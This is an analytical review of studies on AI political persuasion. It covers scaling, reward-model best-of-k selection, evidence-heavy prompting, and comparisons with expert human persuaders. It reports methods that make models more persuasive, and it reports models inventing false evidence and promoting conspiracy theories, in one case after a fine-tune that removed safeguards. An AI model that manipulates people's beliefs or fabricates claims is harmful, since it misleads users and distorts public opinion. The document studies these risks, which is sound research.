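The first experiment compared 13 models on ten issues, then collected about 26,000 more conversations with GPT-4o, on a much wider range of issues, as training data. The second tested persuasion training on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B. It also tested one of the training methods on three of OpenAI's models. The third tested that method on four commercial models: GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o. In the second and third experiments, the control group talked with GPT-4o about a non-political subject such as cats, dogs or iPhones.

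All 19 models had some conversational tuning, so the study has no condition with pretraining only.

### Scale, and two versions of GPT-4o

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's scale by the computation (compute) used to pretrain it. For the open models, their figures work out to six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token, so the measure reflects both the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. The researchers did the ordinary tuning of ten open models themselves, using 100,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. The rest had their developers' post-training.

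| Models | Gain in persuasive effect per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Chat-tuned by the researchers | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Post-trained by their developers | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Models with more pretraining were reliably more persuasive when the tuning was the same, but this relationship nearly disappeared among models tuned by their developers. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 moved opinion by 8.4 points and GPT-4o by 8.6, although GPT-4o probably had about 15 times as much compute. In the third, Grok-3 moved opinion by 9.1 points with an estimated 12 times the compute of GPT-4o. These compute estimates are rough, and the companies do not publish the actual figures. One table in the study's supplement gives an estimate for GPT-4o four times as high as the one in the main analysis.

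The most striking comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and the other from March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as equal in scale and different only in post-training. Across all the conditions of the third experiment, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer who wanted the same gain from scale alone would need to multiply pretraining compute by

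10^(3.50 / 1.59) ≈ 160

That multiple is very uncertain because the slope is in the exponent. The ends of the slope's 95% interval give multiples of about 1,900 and 44. The gap also depends on which conversations one includes, because a reward model helped choose GPT-4o's replies in half of them. Without those, the gap is 3.15 points and the multiple falls to about 96. AISI reports that the difference between the two versions was larger than the predicted gain from a 100-fold increase in compute, which is 3.19 points. That holds for the 3.50-point gap but narrowly fails for the 3.15-point gap.

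On the other hand, the returns to scale may be shrinking, in which case the multiple would be higher. Going from Qwen1.5 0.5B to Qwen1.5 7B took 23 times the compute and added 4.2 points, or about 3 points per tenfold increase in compute. Going from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.1 405B took almost 6 times the compute and added 0.75 points, or about 1 point per tenfold increase. A curve predicted the chat-tuned models' results somewhat better than a straight line did, but not by enough for Hackenburg and colleagues to prefer it.

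OpenAI has not published what it changed between the two versions. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the developers' methods only as opaque and varied, and nothing they report suggests that OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive. The gain may be a side effect of training it to be more thorough, more agreeable to talk to or more likely to cite facts. Outsiders also cannot confirm that post-training was the only difference, because an update to a commercial model could include further pretraining. The comparison shows that two releases of one product can differ by more than 3 points, but not how to reproduce that difference.

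Most of these doubts don't apply to two results in the supplement. The first experiment included two versions of the same pretrained model, Alibaba's open model Qwen1.5 72B. Alibaba had tuned one for chat, and the researchers had tuned the other on their 100,000 conversations. Alibaba's version moved opinion by 8.68 points and the researchers' version by 6.26, a gap of 2.4 points, well outside the margin of error. The 2024 pilot with Llama 2 7B found no such gap, but it was too small to rule one out. So for at least some models, a developer's general post-training can make the model a good deal more persuasive than light chat tuning does.

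It does not always do so. Llama 3.1 405B and the August GPT-4o had similar amounts of pretraining compute, by the main estimate. In the first experiment, Llama with only the researchers' chat tuning moved opinion by 8.70 points, and GPT-4o moved it by 8.43. In the second, GPT-4o moved opinion by 0.9 points more than Llama.

AISI summarises these findings under the heading "Post-training matters more than model scale", which is a reasonable forecast of where the next gains will come from but would be wrong as an account of where the existing skill came from. The smallest chat-tuned model, with 0.5 billion parameters, moved opinion by 1.24 points, while the largest, with 405 billion parameters and the same tuning, moved it by 8.70. That gap of about 7.5 points is much larger than the effect of any post-training method in the study. Pretraining looks weak in the headline comparison because developers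 have already done so much of it that another tenfold increase is enormously expensive.

### Copying successful conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training a model to persuade. The first was supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations. They built the training set in two steps, using conversations from the first experiment.

The researchers first discarded every conversation with a model whose average effect was smaller than that of a single written message from GPT-4o. This removed the five smallest Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. They then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue, their confidence, their demographics and similar information. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the participant ended up furthest above the prediction. That left 9,270 conversations for training and 1,032 for testing.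 They trained the two Llama models, which already had the ordinary chat tuning, for three passes through the training set.

The gain was 0.26 points (95% interval −0.17 to 0.69), which is not statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.93 to 6.72 points and the 405B model from 7.64 to 7.81.

The selection step may explain much of this failure. One person's change of opinion is a weak measure of the conversation's quality, because people differ so much in how they respond. The study's standard errors imply that final opinions varied around the values predicted from starting opinions with a standard deviation of roughly 15 points. Suppose, for illustration, that the conversations themselves differed in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 3 points. The top quarter of participants would then end about 19 points above the prediction on average, but less than 1 point of that would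 come from better conversations and the rest from differences between listeners. A model that imitated the selected conversations perfectly would therefore gain less than a point.

If so, the experiment is better evidence about this way of choosing examples than about imitation in general. It also tested only one recipe on one model family.

### Choosing among twelve replies

For the second method, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on the same kind of noisy data to find what successful conversations had in common, rather than copying individual successes.

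The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one off at every turn, so that a seven-turn conversation became seven examples of increasing length. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a version of GPT-4o as the reward model, which predicted from each example how much the whole conversation would change the participant's mind. They also trained it to predict the participant's next reply, whether the participant would give the latest message a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation afterwards. These extra tasks served only to stop the reward model from memorising its examples.

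Each time the participant sent a message, the persuading model generated 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment). The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. An average conversation of seven turns therefore required at least 84 candidates. The researchers count this best-of-k selection as post-training, although it doesn't change the persuading model's weights.

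Post-training aimed at persuasion added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75) to an average effect of about 7.3 points on the two Llama models. It added much less on commercial models.

| Model | Experiment | Untreated version | With reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Second | 5.93 pp | 8.97 pp | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Second | 7.64 pp | 9.76 pp | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Second | 8.38 pp | 8.09 pp | −0.29 |
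| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Second | 8.55 pp | 8.40 pp | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | Second | 11.44 pp | 11.50 pp | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Third | 8.62 pp | 8.89 pp | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.05 pp | 9.66 pp | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.51 pp | 11.78 pp | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Third | 11.76 pp | 12.74 pp | +0.98 |

The study's best-known number, a 51 percent increase in persuasiveness from post-training, matches the first row of the table, which shows the least persuasive model. The increase was 28 percent for the 405B model and 8 percent for the March version of GPT-4o.

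Combining the two methods, with a fine-tuned Llama writing the candidates and the reward model choosing among them, gave 9.07 points for the small model and 9.93 for the large one. Both are within 0.2 points of the results from using the reward model alone.

The University of Oxford's press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* credits the 51 percent to supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling together. It also quotes Hackenburg saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B matched the August GPT-4o and beat the 405B model, which had 50 times its pretraining compute but no post-training for persuasion. But fine-tuning the 8B model on persuasive conversations contributed little or nothing.

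Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could make small open models highly persuasive and avoid the safeguards on commercial systems. But the small model in their experiment relied on GPT-4o as a reward model to judge a dozen candidate replies at every turn, and GPT-4o had been trained to do this on tens of thousands of paid human conversations. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with a small open reward model to show that the whole system could run on a laptop. The training data would still be expensive to collect, but anyone who had a copy of a trained reward model would not need to collect it.

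### How selection makes a model more persuasive

The gain from choosing the best of several replies depends on three things: how many replies there are, how much they differ, and how well the reward model can tell which is better. If the replies' true effects follow a normal distribution, then

average gain per reply = m × s × r

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and those effects, and m is how far the best of k random draws is above the mean on average, in standard deviations. The value of m is 0.56 for two draws, 1.63 for twelve, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. Each extra candidate adds less than the one before, and going from 12 to 20 raises the gain by only 15 percent.

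The value of r is 1 if the reward model is perfect, in which case the persuader gets the full benefit of the best candidate, and 0 if the reward model is useless, in which case the choice is effectively random. If all the candidates are equally persuasive, s is 0 and even a perfect reward model provides no benefit.

Small advantages could add up over a conversation, as an example with invented values shows. Suppose a conversation has seven replies whose effects add together, the candidates for each reply vary in effect with a standard deviation of half a point, and the reward model's scores correlate with the true effects at 0.4. Choosing the highest-scoring of twelve candidates then gains 1.63 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.33 points per reply. Over seven replies that comes to 2.3 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues measured for the Llama models. A fairly inaccurate reward model could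 therefore produce the whole effect if it were used to choose every reply.

The untreated model wrote every reply in those conversations. Each winning reply was one of a dozen ordinary samples, so by Li and Liu's definition the model could already write it, and the gain counts as elicitation. The full sequence of replies is harder to classify. Random selection would match the reward model's choices at all seven turns only once in 12^7 attempts, or about once in 36 million. This exaggerates how rare a good conversation is, because many other sequences would no doubt have persuaded just as well. Still, the untreated model could not reliably identify its own best replies, so the gain also depended on the reward model, which had learned to identify them from people's reactions.

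Hackenburg and colleagues regard their result as a lower limit on the effect of selection. All the candidates in a conversation followed the same randomly assigned persuasion strategy. If that strategy was storytelling, for example, the reward model could select a better story but not a reply that used evidence instead. Letting it choose between strategies would have increased s.

### Why commercial models gained less

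Across the commercial models, the reward model added 0.63 points on average. It had no measurable effect in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and a small one in the third (0.80 points). These results are compatible, because the second experiment included far fewer conversations with commercial models and its 95% interval (−1.05 to 0.88) contains the third experiment's estimate.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less variation to choose from. In the toy example, with 20 candidates and the same correlation of 0.4, a total gain of 0.8 points requires a standard deviation of 0.15 points per reply instead of 0.5. The commercial models' candidates would therefore need to vary only about 30 percent as much as Llama's.

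This large reduction is plausible because a commercial model's training on human feedback already selects for general quality, though not for persuasion. The two Llama models also fit this explanation, since the smaller one, which probably wrote more unevenly, gained more.

However, the same arithmetic is consistent with another cause. The gain would also be 0.8 points if the candidates varied as much as Llama's but the reward model's correlation fell from 0.4 to 0.12. The researchers cite the spread of the reward model's scores for each model to support their explanation. But a narrow spread would fit both causes, because a reward model also gives similar scores to replies it cannot distinguish. Separating the two causes would require showing many people different candidates from the same point in a conversation and measuring how much the effects varied.

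The results for individual models count against two simpler explanations. The first is that the reward model was unfamiliar with the commercial models' style. But it was trained mostly on conversations with the August GPT-4o and hardly helped that model, while in the third experiment it helped GPT-4.5 and the March GPT-4o more, though neither was in its training data. The second is that these models were already close to the limit of how far people can be persuaded in ten minutes. If so, the most persuasive models should have gained least, but in the third experiment they gained most. Both patterns are only hints, because they rest on differences of about a point, with margins of error nearly as large.

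Greater consistency is probably the best explanation available. If it is right, ordinary post-training and persuasion-targeted selection have partly the same effect, because both bring a typical reply closer to the best the model can already write. Persuasion-targeted selection would therefore add less after thorough ordinary post-training.

### Prompts and personal data

A paragraph of instructions increased the model's persuasiveness about as much as the reward model did. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model one of eight prompts at random in every persuasive conversation. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The most successful prompt told it to act as a canvasser who specialises in evidence, to lead with facts the listener was unlikely to know and to cite specific studies.

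| Prompt | Effect compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|
| Information and evidence | +2.29 pp |
| Free choice among all the strategies | +1.37 pp |
| Debate | +1.26 pp |
| What other people think (social norms) | +0.04 pp |
| Storytelling | −0.02 pp |
| Appeals to the listener's moral values | −0.78 pp |
| Listening first, then persuading (deep canvassing) | −1.53 pp |

The information prompt added 2.29 points (which the study reports as 27 percent), almost the same as the 2.32 points the reward model added to the Llama models. The prompt's gain is a clear case of elicitation because it came from instructions alone. The models could already argue from evidence, and they would have been more persuasive under the basic instruction if they had done so more.

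The prompt that allowed a free choice described six strategies, including the information strategy, and told the model to switch between them depending on what was most persuasive. A model that chose the best strategies should have done at least as well as one restricted to evidence, but the model with this prompt did about 0.9 points worse. Like the reward model's success, this suggests that the models were better at carrying out persuasive strategies than at choosing between them.

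The low scores for storytelling and deep canvassing do not show that these methods are weak in general. Campaigners developed deep canvassing for conversations between people, and participants may not care whether a machine listens to them. Drawing out someone's views also takes time, and participants could leave after two turns.

Many people have worried about personalisation, the use of information about someone to tailor arguments to them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it in three ways. In the first experiment they put the participant's initial rating and written explanation into the prompt. Later they also used age, gender, education, party, ideology and other details, both in the fine-tuning data and as information for the reward model. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The largest gains, of about 0.9 points, came when the reward model had personal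 information while choosing the Llama models' replies.

These results measure the value of giving the model information about a participant in advance. Without it, the model could still read what the participant wrote and answer their particular objections, so even the "generic" conversations were somewhat personalized. Advance information added little to that. It might help more with a single message, where the model can't respond to the reader.

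Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive someone could make a conversation by combining the best choices. They fitted a statistical model that predicted opinion change from the combination of persuader, prompt, training method and personalisation, then selected the 500 conversations with the largest predicted change. They made each prediction using data that excluded that conversation, which avoids the flaw in GPT-3's best-of-three result.

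Those 500 conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the effect was 26.1 points (26.5 in the preprint), compared with 15.2. The most persuasive model in the third experiment, the March GPT-4o with the reward model, averaged 12.7 points across all eight prompts. The information prompt, which worked especially well with that model, probably accounts for much of the difference between 12.7 and 15.9.

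## 2025 to 2026: The number of facts in a conversation, and their accuracy

The information prompt, the reward model and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o all made conversations more persuasive, and all three also increased the number of factual claims the models made. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density, and they argue that it is a key reason some models and methods were more persuasive than others. If they are right, post-training and prompting make a model more persuasive partly by getting it to use more of what it learned in pretraining.

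### How the researchers counted and checked claims

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim from the persuading models' 668,823 messages, which produced 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent of the claims did.

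Two professional fact-checkers repeated the work on 198 messages. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average of theirs at 0.87 for counts and 0.84 for accuracy. The fact-checkers agreed less closely with each other (0.78 for counts and 0.67 for accuracy), so the automatic method seems about as reliable as a single professional.

That test was fairly easy, though. The researchers chose messages that ranged evenly from no claims to ten and from very inaccurate to very accurate, and agreement is easier to reach on such a varied sample. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the method may work less well on models with a different style, such as Grok-3.

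Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on counting claims. They asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", and found the same overall pattern.

### How closely persuasion followed the count

The main analysis compares the eight prompts by their average number of claims and average final opinion, which the researchers calculated separately in four sets of conversations. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

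The correlation, which measures how tightly the prompts follow that line, is much less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate it at 0.76 (interval 0.05 to 0.99) in the preprint and 0.77 (0.09 to 0.99) in the published version. The interval is wide because the estimate depends on differences between only eight prompts, and the data are compatible with anything from a very weak relationship to a nearly perfect one.

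The third experiment, which used four commercial models, shows where the pattern holds and where it fails.

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Information and evidence | 21.8 | +2.81 pp |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.16 pp |
| Free choice among all the strategies | 12.4 | +1.87 pp |
| What other people think (social norms) | 12.0 | −0.91 pp |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.80 pp |
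| Basic | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.47 pp |
| Appeals to moral values | 2.1 | −1.82 pp |

The social norms prompt is the clearest exception. It produced nearly eight more claims per conversation than the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have added 2.3 points, but the prompt was slightly less persuasive than the basic one. The kind of fact seems to matter as well as the number. A claim about how many people support a policy is easy to check, but it may give a listener little reason to support the policy too.

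Hackenburg and colleagues also analysed all the randomised conditions together, including the choice of model and training method. The average number of claims in a condition accounted for 44 percent of the variation in opinions that the conditions could explain, and for 75 percent among the developer post-trained models.

The reward model increased the number of claims in the same cases in which it increased persuasion. On the two Llama models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion. On the commercial models, it added 0.32 claims and 0.80 points in the third experiment, and had no significant effect on claims or persuasion in the second.

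However, these increases are too small to explain the gains in persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims correspond to about 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the reward model's effect on the Llama models. The reward model must have selected mostly for something else, perhaps better-chosen facts or more direct answers to objections. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned account for more of the gain. These rose by 3.28 points on a 100-point scale, and each point was associated with 0.40 points of persuasion, or 1.3 points for the whole increase. But participants gave this rating after the conversation, and people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned a lot.

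Information density better explains the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Without the information prompt, the August version made 2.9 claims per conversation and the March version made 9.4, so whatever OpenAI changed between the two releases roughly tripled the number of claims. The extra claims would account for 1.9 points, more than half of the 3.3-point difference in persuasion under those prompts.

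### Whether the facts do the persuading

Because the researchers assigned prompts at random, they can be confident that the information prompt caused both the extra claims and the extra persuasion. But they did not randomize the number of claims, so 0.30 points is the effect of one more claim only if the prompts changed opinions solely by changing the number of claims. That is unlikely, because a model that cites specific studies probably also writes longer messages, sounds more confident and seems more expert. Any of these could account for part of the effect.

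Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of facts more directly in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In experiments on the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election, participants talked with a model that argued for one of two leading candidates. In one condition, the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence.

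In Canada, conversations under the ordinary instructions increased the share of people who said they would vote for Pierre Poilievre by 7.20 percentage points (95% interval 4.48 to 9.91). When facts were banned, the increase was 2.46 points (0.39 to 4.53), about a third as large. The ban made no significant difference to vote choice for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

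The null results are weak evidence that facts don't matter, because vote choice doesn't register a change in someone who comes to like a candidate more but doesn't switch. The main outcome in these experiments was a scale from 0 to 100 that recorded which candidate people preferred and how strongly. The Canadian result for Poilievre does suggest that facts can be responsible for most of a model's effect, but a ban on evidence, like an instruction to provide it, can change more than the facts in a conversation. A model that has to avoid facts may also sound vaguer and less knowledgeable.

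Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no evidence that a model became less persuasive when they described it to participants as an expert, implying a human one. They conclude that the model persuades through the facts it presents and not through people's attitudes to AI. This makes it unlikely that people change their minds merely because they trust a machine. The model could still persuade by seeming knowledgeable, since a message full of statistics can make any speaker sound like an expert.

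A model's persuasiveness can still depend on how people see it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which participants had short conversations with ChatGPT about economic misconceptions. Those who were led to see it as politically biased were harder to persuade. Facts probably persuade best when the listener has no particular reason to distrust the speaker. Later experiments that limited the length and speed of a model's messages test the effect of the amount of information more directly.

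### More claims, but less accurate ones

Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the third experiment, the information prompt lowered the share of every model's claims that were accurate. The figures below include conversations with and without the reward model.

| Model | Prompt | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
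| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Other prompts | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 pp |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Information | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | Other prompts | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Other prompts | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Information | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 pp |
| Grok-3 | Other prompts | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 pp |
| Grok-3 | Information | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 pp |

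The 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion show the same trade-off. They averaged 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 across all conversations, and 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent overall.

AISI suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts as it makes more claims, and then use weaker material. A rough calculation from the table supports this. The information prompt raised the March GPT-4o's accurate claims per conversation from about 7 to about 17, and its inaccurate claims from 2 to more than 10. So only about 54 percent of the additional claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent of all its claims under the other prompts. About 82 percent of the additional claims were accurate for the August GPT-4o, which added far fewer, but only 28 percent were for Grok-3, which added the most.

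But running out of facts can't be the whole explanation. The August GPT-4o made 10.9 claims per conversation under the information prompt, and 84 percent were accurate. The March version made fewer claims than that under the other prompts, but only 78 percent were accurate. If the two versions had the same pretraining, as Hackenburg and colleagues assume, they had much the same facts to draw on. The newer post-training seems to have increased the number of claims and, separately, made them less accurate.

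The accuracy figures also vary between experiments. Under the information prompt, 56 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate in the second experiment and 72 percent in the third, although the model, prompt and set of issues were the same and the number of claims was similar. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between experiments.

The reward model made the Llama models substantially more persuasive, with a small drop of 2.22 points in their share of accurate claims. It only chose among the models' own replies, which limited how much fabrication it could introduce, and reinforcement learning does not have that limit.

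By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and hardly affected persuasion. This is probably because most of the available training conversations came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than either Llama model. Imitating GPT-4o may have helped the Llama models state facts more accurately without making them better at choosing which facts to use.

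A model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same chat tuning, the larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the first experiment, 40 percent of the smallest model's claims were accurate, compared with 74 percent of the largest model's. Alibaba's own version of Qwen1.5 72B was also more persuasive than the version the researchers had tuned, and 82 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 74 percent. More pretraining gives a model more accurate information, and good post-training can help it use that information. Accuracy falls when a developer or a prompt pushes the model to make more claims than it can support.

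### Whether false claims persuade better

The drop in accuracy could be a side effect of making more claims, or false claims could be more persuasive in themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing Llama 3.1 405B under a prompt to use fabricated information with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The fabrication prompt did not make the model more persuasive. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller than with the ordinary prompt, a difference that is not statistically significant (95% interval −1.74 to 0.28).

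This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the instruction lowered the model's share of accurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. Models in that experiment made about nine claims per conversation under the information prompt, so that is about one more false claim in every four or five conversations. Even if false claims were very persuasive, the effect of such a small change would be hard to detect.

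The researchers also compared conditions with the same number of claims but different numbers of inaccurate ones. More inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion in any of their datasets. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. Grok-3 fits this pattern, since it made more claims than any other model but persuaded less than GPT-4.5 or the March GPT-4o. However, models that get facts wrong may also argue badly in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that listeners noticed the errors. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies were not more compelling than the truth.

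However, models do not have equally good facts for every position. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. In a passage quoted by Nature Asia (2025), they warn that this imbalance can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when the model's instructions require it to be truthful.

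### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most political positions have some true facts in their favour, so a persuader doesn't need to invent any. Conspiracy theories are harder to argue for with true facts alone. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories in the first three studies as false.

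Every group in these studies had a persuasive conversation, so the results compare participants before and after it rather than with a control group. Earlier experiments of the same kind found almost no change among people who talked with a model about a different topic.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. This model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The second study used the standard GPT-4o, with permission to invent evidence. That model raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9 points. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant in either study. Removing the safeguards made little difference because the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations.

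In the third study, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, instead of allowing it to invent evidence. The share of clearly false claims in favour of the theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. Arguments for the theories raised belief by only 4.55 points, while arguments against them still lowered it by 10.98.

The second and third studies recruited participants separately, and those in the third were about eleven years younger on average. These differences probably do not explain the drop, because they should have weakened the arguments against the theories too, and the effect of those arguments did not change significantly.

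The instruction made the model less persuasive in two ways. In 14.8 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not do so, and often argued against the theory. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. In the other conversations, the model argued for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64 percent of the standard model's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop largely to the model's failure to comply. In their data, though, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much, accounting for about 4 of the 7 points lost.

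This result complicates the idea that persuasion depends on the number of facts. Conversations in the second and third studies contained almost the same number of substantive claims, 12.6 and 12.0 on average across both directions, and the model wrote about 1,250 words in each, yet the arguments for conspiracy theories lost most of their effect. In the first study, the model persuaded at least as well with about 820 words and 12.9 claims, so length can't explain that result either. The content of the claims must have mattered, and the most useful claims for a false theory were often false.

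A model can also mislead with true claims by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. In the second study, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points. A fact-checker who looks at claims one at a time would miss paltering, and an accuracy score like the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' study would not reflect it.

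The fourth study tested four newer commercial models, again with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Attempted to promote the theory | False claims when promoting it | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief at least as much as Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, though the share of its claims that were false was about half as large. Making more false claims therefore did not make a model more persuasive. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory despite its instructions, and belief fell. It could probably have argued for one, since the much older GPT-4o could. Its developer's post-training probably changed which arguments it would make and left its ability to make them intact.

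## 2026: Ordinary assistants against expert human persuaders

Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points with only a prompt, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic had trained it to persuade. Comparing such assistants with skilled people is another way to judge how persuasive they already are. Earlier comparisons used people of unknown skill, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers tested assistants against people they paid for results, and then against experts.

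### A quiz with paid persuaders

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and the rest took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some quiz takers worked alone, and the others exchanged messages with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy, and human persuaders could earn one for persuading quiz takers.

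When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent when a human argued for it. Claude's lead was about 3 points for right answers and 10 points for wrong ones. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Accuracy fell to 55.1 percent when Claude argued for the wrong answer, and to 62.4 percent when a human did.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question of the quiz, while the humans' success stayed level. Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they saw that the model was unreliable.

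Claude also wrote between five and six times as much text as the human persuaders, who had the same number of partners. It sent 9,027 messages averaging 29 words, while they sent 3,538 averaging 13 words. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude succeeded by expressing more conviction, but their experiment can't rule out that it succeeded by giving people more to read. The humans it was compared with were also not skilled persuaders.

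### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

For *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sought the most persuasive people they could find. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

The first three experiments followed much the same design as the 2025 study, with ten British policy positions and with human persuaders alongside the models. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

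The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers did not train them further or use a reward model to select their replies, and only gave each model the information prompt that had worked best in their 2025 study. Some such instruction is probably necessary. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models changed people's political answers when researchers told the models to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when the models simply provided information.

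The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was a representative sample of British adults. The second was the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters also voted on which policy positions to use, choosing those they expected to argue best. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

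| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 an hour | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

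The bonus per conversation depended on how persuasive a persuader was relative to the models. The four best persuaders in each group won prizes of £250 to £1,000, except among the random laypeople, where the top tenth received £10 each.

Even the best individual persuaders seem to have been less persuasive than the models were on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with the models' average of 13.9. These estimates are conservative because the method pulls each person's result towards the group average to allow for luck. But an analysis without that adjustment also found no more high scorers than chance would produce.

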